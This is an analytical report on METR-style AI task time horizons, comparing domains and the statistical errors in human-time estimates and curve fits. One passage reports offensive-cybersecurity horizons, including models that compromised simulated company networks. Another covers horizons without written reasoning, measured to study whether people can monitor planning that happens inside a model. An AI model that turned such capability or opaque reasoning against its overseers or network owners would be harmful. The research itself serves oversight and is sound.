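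The adjustment widens the gap in length between the easiest and hardest questions from a factor of five to a factor of about 50, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. A model series that moves from the easiest questions to the hardest in a given time therefore appears to make 2.4 times as many doublings. METR's doubling time for its mock AIME was about three months, near the fast end of the range it found for software and reasoning. Without the adjustment, it would have been about seven months. Allowing for failures is reasonable, since a question that nine in ten contestants get wrong is harder than its working time suggests. But METR did not make this adjustment for its own suite, so part of the apparent difference in growth between mathematics and software comes from how METR defined task length.

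### Levels and doubling times in 2025

| Domain and benchmark | Source of human times | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research tasks (METR's original suite) | Mostly timed attempts | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Two experts per question | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Contest mathematics (MATH, mock AIME) | One person's attempts; exam timing | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
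| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | Rules of thumb | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | Recorded demonstrations | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Distance at assumed speeds | – | About 20 months |
| Video questions (Video-MME) | Length of the video | Not meaningful | – |

These horizon lengths are now out of date. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR had reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on their new task suite. The differences between domains are still informative, although nobody has repeated the whole comparison with current models.

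The horizons for software, science questions and contest problems are within a factor of four of each other. If horizons double every four months, a fourfold difference amounts to eight months of progress. Some of the difference must come from the estimates of how long humans take, since some of these times were measured and others are based on rules of thumb.

Even two kinds of programming can have very different slopes. METR calculated that LiveCodeBench's hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as its easy ones for its slope to match that of METR's suite, but METR estimates that they take only five times as long. Taken at face value, those figures imply a slope of about 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.6 on METR's suite. An agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes on both would then have an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes on LiveCodeBench and 20 minutes on METR's suite.

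### A two-year lag in computer use

Computer use is the clear exception in horizon length. OSWorld tests agents on a desktop they see as images, while WebArena tests them on websites whose page structure they can read as text. As of March 2025, the best horizons on both were about 50 times shorter than those in the cluster, a gap equal to about two years of growth.

If horizons double every four months, METR's full range of 40 to 100 times shorter gives a lag of 21 to 27 months. The lag is more sensitive to the doubling time. A factor of 50 means a lag of 11 months if horizons double every two months and 34 months if they double every six, and both rates occur within METR's cluster.

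According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people take a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks, and the best systems in 2025 scored a little over 40%. Adjusting for human failures lengthens the typical task to 155 seconds. As a rough check on the horizon's level, if all the tasks were that long, a score of 42% with a slope of 0.6 would give a horizon of about 107 seconds, which is 56 times shorter than 100 minutes.

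The cause of the lag is less clear. More than 75% of the failures that OSWorld's developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. METR therefore suggests poor tooling as one explanation, but doubts that it explains the lag on WebArena. If clicking is the main obstacle on OSWorld, a better way of controlling the mouse could remove much of the lag there at once, instead of over two years of steady growth.

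This kind of weakness would matter little for machine-learning research engineering, which agents can do almost entirely through code and text commands. But the example shows that one weak skill can shorten the horizon for a whole domain. In machine learning, that skill might be interpreting noisy results, which agents may not improve at as fast as they improve at programming.

### Similar growth within the cluster

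METR summarises the study as showing similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels. The trends are similar in shape, since no domain in the study showed clearly slower than exponential growth, but their rates differ considerably.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 64-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold |
| 20 months (driving) | 1.5-fold |

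The time horizons of two domains at opposite ends of METR's cluster would move apart by a factor of 16 in one year. The individual estimates are noisy, so the true spread may be smaller, but growth rates described as "similar" can differ enough to make a forecast for machine learning badly wrong.

METR estimated the driving trend differently, counting an hour without a disengagement (when a person takes over from the software) as success on an hour-long task. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between them, the chance of driving t minutes without one is exp(−t/k). The 50% horizon is the time at which this chance falls to one half, which is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. The data come from Tesla owners and tracking apps, and owners may use the system only where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't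 publish the data METR would need. The slow growth may therefore reflect Tesla's progress more than that of automated driving in general.

Driving still matters to the comparison because its data come from actual use, whereas all the other trends come from benchmarks. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, since researchers favour tasks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can train models on such tasks. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect rapid progress. Either habit would make growth look faster and more uniform than it is across work in general.

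There are also too few domains with short horizons to show how such domains develop. METR's evidence comes from OSWorld and WebArena, and it had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume the slope. METR says it doesn't know whether domains that start far behind will catch up or stagnate. If machine-learning engineering turned out to have much shorter horizons than software, computer use would be almost the only precedent for how fast the gap might close.

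A shared training method, reinforcement learning on tasks that programs can check, could explain why growth is similar within the cluster. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, both on METR's horizons and on an index of mathematics benchmarks. It warns that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Why video length and pay failed as measures of difficulty

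Horizons are meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for the agent, and video length has too weak an effect on difficulty to meet this condition. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in those groups are one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is roughly 0.15, well below METR's cutoff. METR extrapolated that success would fall below 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long, far longer than any in the benchmark.

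Part of the problem is that a person can skip to the relevant moment, so an hour of video isn't an hour of work. METR also checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between length and success. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions in another benchmark, CG-Bench, where annotators had marked the segments needed to answer each question. Success fell by only 0.9 percentage points each time the relevant footage doubled in length, with a confidence interval that included zero.

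METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps. When a task has many steps that can each go wrong, their chances of success multiply, so every added step lowers the overall chance of success. But a question about a long film may still depend on only two or three moments.

A machine-learning task might take a person eight hours, of which six are spent waiting for a training run and only two making decisions. If the waiting counts towards the task's length, an agent could have a long horizon on such tasks without being able to carry out a long sequence of difficult steps. An eight-hour software task usually contains more continuous work.

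Price was no better as a measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with known prices. METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR because the jobs resemble the software tasks in its own suite, where human time predicts success well. METR recommends reporting a model's earnings or percentage score on SWE-Lancer instead of a horizon in dollars.

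### No separate series for machine learning

METR's cross-domain study includes machine-learning tasks only as part of METR's original suite and doesn't report them as a separate series, so it can't show whether agents lag on machine-learning engineering.

Machine-learning engineering resembles the benchmarks in the study's cluster in that it is text-based and, for many tasks, automatically scored. If it belongs in that cluster, its horizon should be within about a factor of four of the horizon for software. This is less certain for work with slow or ambiguous feedback, since none of the benchmarks in the cluster has such feedback.

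### Offensive cybersecurity

METR's mixture also includes cybersecurity, for which researchers have measured separate horizons. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons doubled about every five months. METR's pooled horizon at the time was about an hour and a half, about 15 times longer.

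Much of that gap may come from the human times. Some were the times of the first team to solve a problem in a competition, and Peters used these to estimate the length of other tasks. A winning team is much faster than a typical expert, so using its time underestimates both the task's length and the agent's horizon. Peters agreed on LessWrong that this could be a significant reason for the low horizon estimates. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) also lists the use of a single attempt per task as a limitation.

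A follow-up study by Lyptus Research gave very different horizon lengths. Lyptus is a non-profit that grew out of the project and extended its work, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Ten professional security experts took part in the study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. The doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

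The estimated horizon rose 30-fold between the two studies, from six minutes to three hours, although their models were only about eight months apart. At Peters's original rate, horizons would have grown about threefold in that time. The remaining factor of ten presumably reflects the change in tasks and human times. A tenfold error in machine-learning task times would be enough to create or conceal a lag of more than a year.

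The estimated horizon also depends on how much computing the agent can use. The three-hour figure applies when each agent can use two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a larger budget, The Decoder reports a horizon of 10.5 hours. Three hours is a quarter of METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, while 10.5 hours is close to it. A comparison between machine learning and software would be just as uncertain if the two sets of tasks had different token limits.

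The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also estimated horizons, using experts' times for more than a third of its tasks and estimated times for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports horizons at 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, including a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

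| Series | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 50% | To mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's pooled suite, calculated by AISI | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

AISI's comparison with METR is the closest available, because it uses the same success rate and nearly the same period. Leaving out any one model gives an AISI doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes METR's 4.2. On this evidence, growth in cybersecurity is hard to distinguish from growth in METR's mix of tasks.

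The agreement might not last. Three months earlier, in November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Its later tests use simulated company networks, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the hardest network in every completed run.

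Cybersecurity provides some evidence that task horizons in a specialised technical field can grow at about the same rate as in software. This is encouraging for machine learning, but the two fields differ in how tasks end. A security exercise usually ends when the agent obtains a secret or gains access, which is unambiguous and quick to check. Many machine-learning tasks end with a score that the agent could always have improved.

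### Answers without written reasoning

Horizons also depend on how much reasoning a model can write down before it answers. Researchers interested in whether people can monitor AI systems have measured horizons when the model has to answer immediately. Any planning then has to happen inside the network, where nobody can read it.

In these tests, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% interval from under one minute to about an hour. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did too well for its horizon to be measured reliably. Its fitted horizon across 31 benchmarks with short answers was 2.5 hours, but the interval had a lower limit of 13 minutes and no upper limit.

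This is because the fit has a shallow slope. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon was one minute, 1/150 of its 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.19 per doubling of human time. METR excludes individual results with slopes below 0.25 because human time is then too weak a predictor of success, so it would have excluded this one.

The researchers tried to fix the estimate by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail all of them. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour, and the slope rose to 0.38. Critics objected that the assumption largely determines the result. The model's actual results don't rule out a success rate near 50% on new tasks of two to four hours.

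The results for individual benchmarks are more informative than the pooled horizon. Among the 16 benchmarks that gave usable estimates, GPT-6 Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting suspicious actions by another AI, a factor of about 600 under the same set of rules. Its horizon was 24 minutes on competition mathematics and 28 seconds on crosswords.

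None of these tasks is machine-learning research engineering, and an agent that has to answer immediately can't run an experiment and respond to the result. But the range shows that a pooled horizon can be a poor guide to one kind of task within the pool. Written reasoning and tools may narrow the differences, because they let a model work through many problems that it can't solve immediately. METR's cluster, where all the models could reason in writing, had a range of only about four.

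### Reproducing papers in different sciences

Most comparisons between domains change the kind of task along with the subject. Contest mathematics, for example, also differs from METR's software tasks in format, length and scoring. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) avoids much of this problem by setting the same kind of task in 12 research areas.

In each of the 93 tasks, the agent receives a published paper, a description of the result to reproduce and scientific software for that field, such as a simulator for antennas or molecules. It has to rebuild the experiment and submit a program that produces the evidence. The evaluators rerun the program in a clean environment and score only its output against a hidden list of expert-written criteria.

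The average score across ten combinations of model and scaffold ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. These are partial scores, so they don't translate directly into horizons. If they were success rates on tasks of equal length, with a slope of 0.6, the horizons would differ by nearly four doublings, or a factor of about 15. Subject matter can evidently make a large difference even when the format stays the same, although some areas may have received harder papers.

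Machine learning is not one of the 12 areas, so the benchmark does not rank it. The nearest area is robotics and embodied AI, where agents work with simulated robots and environments. Wu and colleagues left machine learning out because earlier benchmarks already concentrate on it, and they describe its software as relatively uniform. In other sciences, an agent may also have to choose physical settings in unfamiliar software and recognise when a simulation has failed to converge. These differences give some reason to expect better results on machine-learning papers, but testing this directly would require machine-learning tasks scored by the same rules.

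The agents were weakest at validation, which covers analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. They averaged 43% on it, compared with 63% for building the scientific model and 62% for executing it. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both building and execution, only 53 counted as full reproductions, which required an overall score above 90%. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results.

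Machine-learning experiments need validation too, and a benchmark that scores only whether the code runs or how low the error gets would miss an agent's weakness at validation. *PaperBenchX* can't be used to estimate how much that weakness would limit an agent's task horizon, because nobody has timed people reproducing the same papers. Its time limits, which range from 4 to 72 hours, apply only to the agents' running time.

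## Statistical checks on human times and curve fitting

The people METR timed on machine-learning and security tasks were less experienced than those it timed on software tasks. This may inflate the horizons in those two fields, by an amount that depends on how much slower the less experienced people were.

Suppose the machine-learning contractors needed 1.5 times as long as people with the software contractors' experience would have. METR would then record a four-hour machine-learning task as a six-hour one. The success curve depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the task's length, so multiplying every length by 1.5 multiplies every fitted horizon by 1.5 and leaves the slope unchanged. An agent with a true horizon of four hours in both fields would appear to have a six-hour horizon in machine learning. That difference is 0.58 doublings, so at METR's doubling time of 131 days, machine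 learning would wrongly appear 11 weeks ahead of software.

The same error does not affect the doubling time, because making every model's horizon 1.5 times too long leaves the ratios between horizons unchanged.

RE-Bench fixes the task length, so less experienced people would instead lower the pass mark, which would also make the agents look better. Kwa and colleagues point out that the contractors' use of AI tools may have raised the pass mark, and the two errors cancel to an unknown extent.

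### Errors that vary with task length

A timing error does change the doubling time if it is larger for long tasks than for short ones, or the reverse. Let t be a task's true length and suppose the recorded length is c × tᵃ. An agent with a true horizon h then has a recorded horizon of c × hᵃ, and:

recorded doubling time = true doubling time / a

The constant c affects only the level, while the exponent a stretches or compresses the scale. If a is 2, every true doubling counts as two doublings.

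Kwa and colleagues may have encountered this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. Its human times are annotators' estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. The annotators underestimated contractors' times most severely on the easiest tasks, so their estimates span a wider range than the actual times. If the estimates rose with roughly the square of the actual times, that would explain the whole difference in doubling time, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too. Both consist largely of software work, so their doubling times differed twofold with little change of field.

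In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) argues that errors of this kind would have little effect on its doubling time, because its tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If an error grew steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of 2.3 on the longest, it would add or remove 1.2 doublings and change the doubling time by about 9%.

A series for machine learning alone would be much more sensitive to errors in the human time estimates. Tasks of one to 16 hours span only four doublings, so the same error within that range would change the doubling time by about 30%. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has similarly warned that, because so few long tasks in the pooled suite have measured times, a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

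### The November 2026 re-analysis

METR's standard analysis treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis allowed for uncertainty from failed attempts, averages based on only a few attempts, and estimated times for tasks that nobody completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10%.

Horizon levels were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on horizons by only 14%, because random errors on different tasks tend to cancel. A systematic error, which would bias the times in the same direction, could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3.

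METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long tasks take people. Of about 460 attempts on its HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful ones. If two people finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after six, METR records four hours, although the third person's attempt suggests that the task can take more than six. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

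Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts because contractors earned more by guessing or giving up early and moving on to another task, and some lacked the necessary expertise. Such failures are weak evidence of how hard a task is for an AI. But the researchers acknowledged that leaving them out makes recorded lengths too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. They warned that they might therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement. The small changes in doubling time that ErnestScribbler found suggest that this effect is minor.

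Correcting for contractors' failures affects a comparison between fields only if the correction differs between them. If software and machine-learning contractors failed equally often and for similar reasons, counting failures would lengthen both horizons by about the same proportion. If the correction applied only to machine learning, it would add seven to ten weeks of apparent progress in that field.

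*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the failures differently, defining the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than the people METR timed. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

Much of that difference could arise because human success also falls with task length, which puts the new horizon where two declining curves cross. If the
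curves decline at similar rates, a small improvement by the AI moves the crossing a long way. With slopes β for the AI and β_H for people, the crossing moves β/(β − β_H) times as many doublings as the 50% horizon does. A human slope 72% as steep as the AI's would be enough to shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. A comparison between fields would therefore depend on how often people failed in each, and METR's pay scheme affected that.

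ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would be a further source of bias. If METR recorded one-hour tasks correctly but the people on 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as the rest, it would record those tasks as eight hours, and four true doublings would look like three. A recorded doubling time of 131 days would then really be 98 days, so progress would be faster than METR's trend suggests. Testing this requires data on who attempted each task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

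The difference in experience between fields could have the opposite effect on the pooled trend. If machine-learning tasks are more common among the suite's longer tasks, less experienced people did more of the long tasks. That would inflate METR's recorded times most at the long end and make growth look faster than it was. Only a record of who did each task would show which bias is larger.

### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

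Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Using results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, which all the AIs share:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of a particular AI, β is a common slope, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve may be nonlinear but never decreases. In a fuller version of the model, each task also has its own difficulty, which may lie above or below the curve, and the deviations of related tasks may be correlated.

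The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting the curves on four, predicting results on the fifth, and repeating this for each group. Both models predicted better than a straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

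The time people spend on instructions may help explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of contractors and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If one task takes longer than another mainly because its instructions are longer, the extra minutes add little difficulty for a model, which can read the instructions in seconds.

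The flat stretch makes comparisons unreliable when two fields have horizons of different lengths. Suppose an agent has a horizon of four minutes in one field and 15 minutes in another, and both fields have the same curve as METR's suite. The fourfold ratio would suggest a lag of about eight months, but the difference in ability would be small. The same ratio between horizons of one hour and four hours would reflect a much larger difference. A field would also appear to progress quickly while its horizon passed through the flat stretch and more slowly afterwards.

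Computer use in 2025 may be an example. Its horizon and that of software were 5.6 doublings apart, and nearly four of those doublings lie between 2 and 30 minutes. If computer-use tasks had a similar flat stretch, a fairly small improvement could have closed most of the gap. But Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curve to METR's tasks, and other fields may have flat stretches elsewhere or none.

Current comparisons between software and machine learning involve horizons of many hours, where the curve is close to straight, and the newest models' results barely change under the new fit. The risk may return with longer tasks. METR's TH1.1 suite has no tasks over 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising evenly beyond that range. At several days, the curve could flatten or steepen differently in each field, and no one would have measured it.

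Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' fitted abilities without converting them into minutes. Once rescaled, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's trend therefore seems to track ability well, even where its conversion into human time is inaccurate.

### METR's modelling choices

In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected all of its published horizons. The fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, a technique known as regularization, and the penalty made every success curve too shallow. For a strong model that passes most tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. Weak models' horizons usually came out too short. Together, these errors made growth look slightly too fast. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

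The choice of curve matters more. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. If a model passes only 90% of a group of tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%, those failures make the fitted curve shallower and move the point where success falls to 50% to longer tasks.

METR showed that improving a model's results on short tasks can lower its estimated 50% horizon. When it changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Fitting reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

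This could create a false gap between software and machine-learning horizons. Careless failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve and lengthen the horizon, and they would occur in a software suite with many trivial tasks but not in a machine-learning suite with none. For a model like Opus 4.6, this alone could make the software horizon a third longer, equal to nearly two months of horizon growth.

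Noise in human times has a similar effect at the long end. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest only because their recorded times are too high, so the most capable models' horizons tend to be overestimated.

To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the fitted horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. This lowered the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers this result very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 changed little, so the correction would make recent growth somewhat slower.

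Agents could appear to have longer or shorter time horizons in a field with estimated human times than in one with measured times, even if they were equally good at both. A field's doubling time could also be misleading if its long tasks had estimated times and its short ones had measured times.

Horizons at 80% reliability are even less suitable for comparing fields. METR's alternative curves raised them by up to 100%, while *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) concludes that the published values are wrong by a factor of ten. Moss also fitted four shapes of growth trend to the TH1.1 data. All four fitted almost equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts diverged strongly. If data from the whole suite can't distinguish steady exponential growth from other plausible shapes, the machine-learning tasks within it won't show whether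 growth in that field has accelerated.

### Results on RE-Bench

METR's March note also contains some of the most direct evidence on machine learning. METR keeps most of its tasks private but has published 34, including all five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1. Removing the published tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR traced the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench.

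| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success | Opus 4.6 success |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model to chat | 0% | 100% |
| Get an older model to solve contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's damaged embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 always succeeded on the fifth task, so its average success rate across all five was 40%. A pooled horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6 give a predicted success rate of 41% on eight-hour tasks. Opus 4.5 therefore did about as well on these machine-learning research engineering tasks as expected from its overall horizon.

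Opus 4.6's overall horizon on the private tasks predicts a success rate of about 48% at eight hours, but the model averaged more than 95% on the four tasks in the table. That score is too close to 100% to estimate a horizon from, but it suggests that the model was better at this kind of machine-learning work than its overall horizon implied.

Training on the published tasks could have produced the same jump. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. METR notes that the tasks involve optimising a score, which the model is particularly good at in general. The result may not extend to research engineering with less clear goals.

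Five tasks are also very few, even with several runs of each. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Repeated runs therefore add little information, and the RE-Bench comparison is based on little more than five observations.

### How large a gap could errors produce?

The table converts the main errors in horizon level into months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

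| Source of error | Change in 50% horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Factor of 2 either way | 4.3 months |
| Systematic error in human times | Factor of 2.3 either way | 5.2 months |
| Counting failed attempts | 28–47% longer | 1.5–2.4 months |
| Alternative success curves | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 2.7 months |
| Removing noise from human times (Opus 4.6) | About 36% shorter | About 2.8 months |

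Errors in the choice of tasks partly cancel when two models attempt the same suite, but not when machine learning is compared with software, because the tasks are different. A rough total error for comparing the two fields includes the choice of tasks twice, once for each field, and the next three errors once each. These errors are 1, 1, 1.2, 0.56 and 0.62 doublings. If they are independent, the square root of the sum of their squares is about two doublings, or a factor of four.

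As a rule of thumb, these errors alone could produce a fourfold gap between machine-learning and software horizons, equivalent to nearly nine months of progress. They could therefore account for WeirdML's fourfold lead over METR's mixture. With only a few dozen machine-learning tasks, even a fivefold or sixfold gap could be due to error. These errors alone could not plausibly produce a fiftyfold gap like the one in computer use.

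Comparisons of doubling times between two fields are more reliable if the human times in both come from the same method. METR's 95% interval for its own doubling time extends about 20% either way, and revising the task suite shortened the estimate by a fifth. A difference of up to about a third between machine learning and software could therefore be due to error. When one field has measured human times and the other has estimates, as with METR's suite and SWE-bench Verified, even a twofold difference is weak evidence of a real difference between the fields.

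A real difference of a third in doubling time would still matter. If software horizons doubled every 131 days and machine-learning horizons every 175, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If the horizons started equal, the gap would take nearly three years to become fourfold, which current methods could reliably detect.

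## Agents and experts given equal time on research-engineering problems

In an equal-time comparison, agents and human experts work on the same problem for the same number of hours, and researchers compare their scores. This method doesn't need estimates of how long tasks take people, so it avoids the errors those estimates introduce.

The problem has to be open-ended, such as making a training script run faster without harming the model it produces. Nobody can finish it, so each participant keeps improving a solution until time runs out. A program scores each version on a continuous scale, for example by the percentage of running time saved. Plotting the best score so far against time gives one curve for the agents and another for the experts.

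Giving agents and experts equal time suits machine-learning research engineering, where much of the work is improving a measurable score. But an agent that beats experts at machine learning may beat them by even more on software in general, so its lead in machine learning doesn't show that its time horizons in the two domains match.

### Curves that cross

Suppose, as an invented example, that the score is the percentage of running time saved. An agent's average score after t hours is 30t/(t + 1), and an expert's is 60t/(t + 8). The agent improves faster at first, but its average score approaches a limit of 30%, compared with 60% for the expert.

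| Hours worked | Agent's average score | Expert's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 7% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 24% | 20% |
| 6 | 26% | 26% |
| 8 | 27% | 30% |
| 16 | 28% | 40% |

The agent leads the expert after two hours and trails after eight. Their curves cross at six hours, the time limit at which they do equally well on one problem that neither has completed. This crossing point is therefore different from a six-hour task horizon.

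### Turning a score into a pass or fail

To include RE-Bench in METR's horizon suites, Kwa and colleagues used people's average eight-hour score as the pass mark, which is 30% in the example. The agent's average is slightly lower, but its scores vary between runs. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about a quarter of its runs pass. With METR's average slope of 0.6, that success rate on an eight-hour task implies a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours.

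The results are very different at other time limits. In each row of the next table, the agent has as much time as the expert and must reach the expert's average score to pass.

| Time limit | Pass mark | Agent runs that pass | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12% | 95% | 54 hours |
| 4 hours | 20% | 79% | 18 hours |
| 8 hours | 30% | 25% | 2.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 40% | 1% | 4 minutes |

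The implied horizon for one agent on one problem ranges from four minutes to 54 hours because the slope of 0.6 comes from other tasks. In the example, the log-odds of passing fall by about 2.5 for each doubling of the time limit, roughly four times as steeply as the 0.6 slope, because the expert keeps improving after the agent has almost stopped. The pass rate is exactly 50% at six hours, so a horizon fitted to pass marks at many time limits would be close to the crossing point.

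The conversion also depends on how consistent the agent is. If its scores had the same average but a standard deviation of one percentage point instead of five, fewer than one run in 2,000 would pass at eight hours, and the implied horizon would be about four seconds.

METR's real estimates avoid such extremes because RE-Bench supplies only a few of the tasks in its fit, and the other tasks largely determine the slope. But the pass threshold still exaggerates some differences between models. If the agent in the example raised its average score from 27% to 35%, its pass rate at eight hours would rise from 25% to 84%. Claude Opus 4.6's large lead over Opus 4.5 on RE-Bench could likewise reflect a moderate improvement in scores that were already near the threshold.

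### Several attempts for the price of one expert

Giving agents and experts equal time leaves open how many attempts the agent should get. Instead of one eight-hour run, the agent in the example could make four two-hour runs and submit the best. Its expected score would then be 25%, slightly below the 27% from the single long run. The best of 32 two-hour runs would have an expected score of just over 30%, about the same as the expert's after eight hours.

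Those 32 runs total 64 agent-hours, but they could run in parallel and finish in two hours. If an agent-hour costs $5 and an expert's hour costs $150, the runs cost $320 and the expert's eight hours cost $1,200. The agent does worse than the expert when each gets one eight-hour attempt, but it matches the expert at about a quarter of the cost when it gets 32 two-hour attempts.

Choosing the highest-scoring run works only if the runs differ in quality and the score shows which is best. If the scores differed only because of measurement noise, the chosen run would probably do no better than the others when measured again.

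### From RE-Bench to the expenditure horizon

The equal-time design dates from RE-Bench in 2024. In a July 2026 note on the cost of optimisation, METR (2026) summarises the result as agents doing better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. It reports the same pattern for PaperBench (2025), in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers.

METR explains the pattern by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement. It finds those quickly and then gains little from further effort, while people continue to find others. This would also explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain.

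The note uses the crossing point to define an expenditure horizon, the budget in dollars at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person at smaller budgets and worse value at larger ones. The budget can include wages, model use and computing for experiments, so the comparison covers costs that a task horizon does not specify. Continuous scores also need fewer runs than pass-or-fail scores to distinguish between models.

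METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. In an earlier note, METR (2026) wrote that such competitions are appealing because the work resembles real AI research and the history of records gives a rough idea of how much human effort the progress took.

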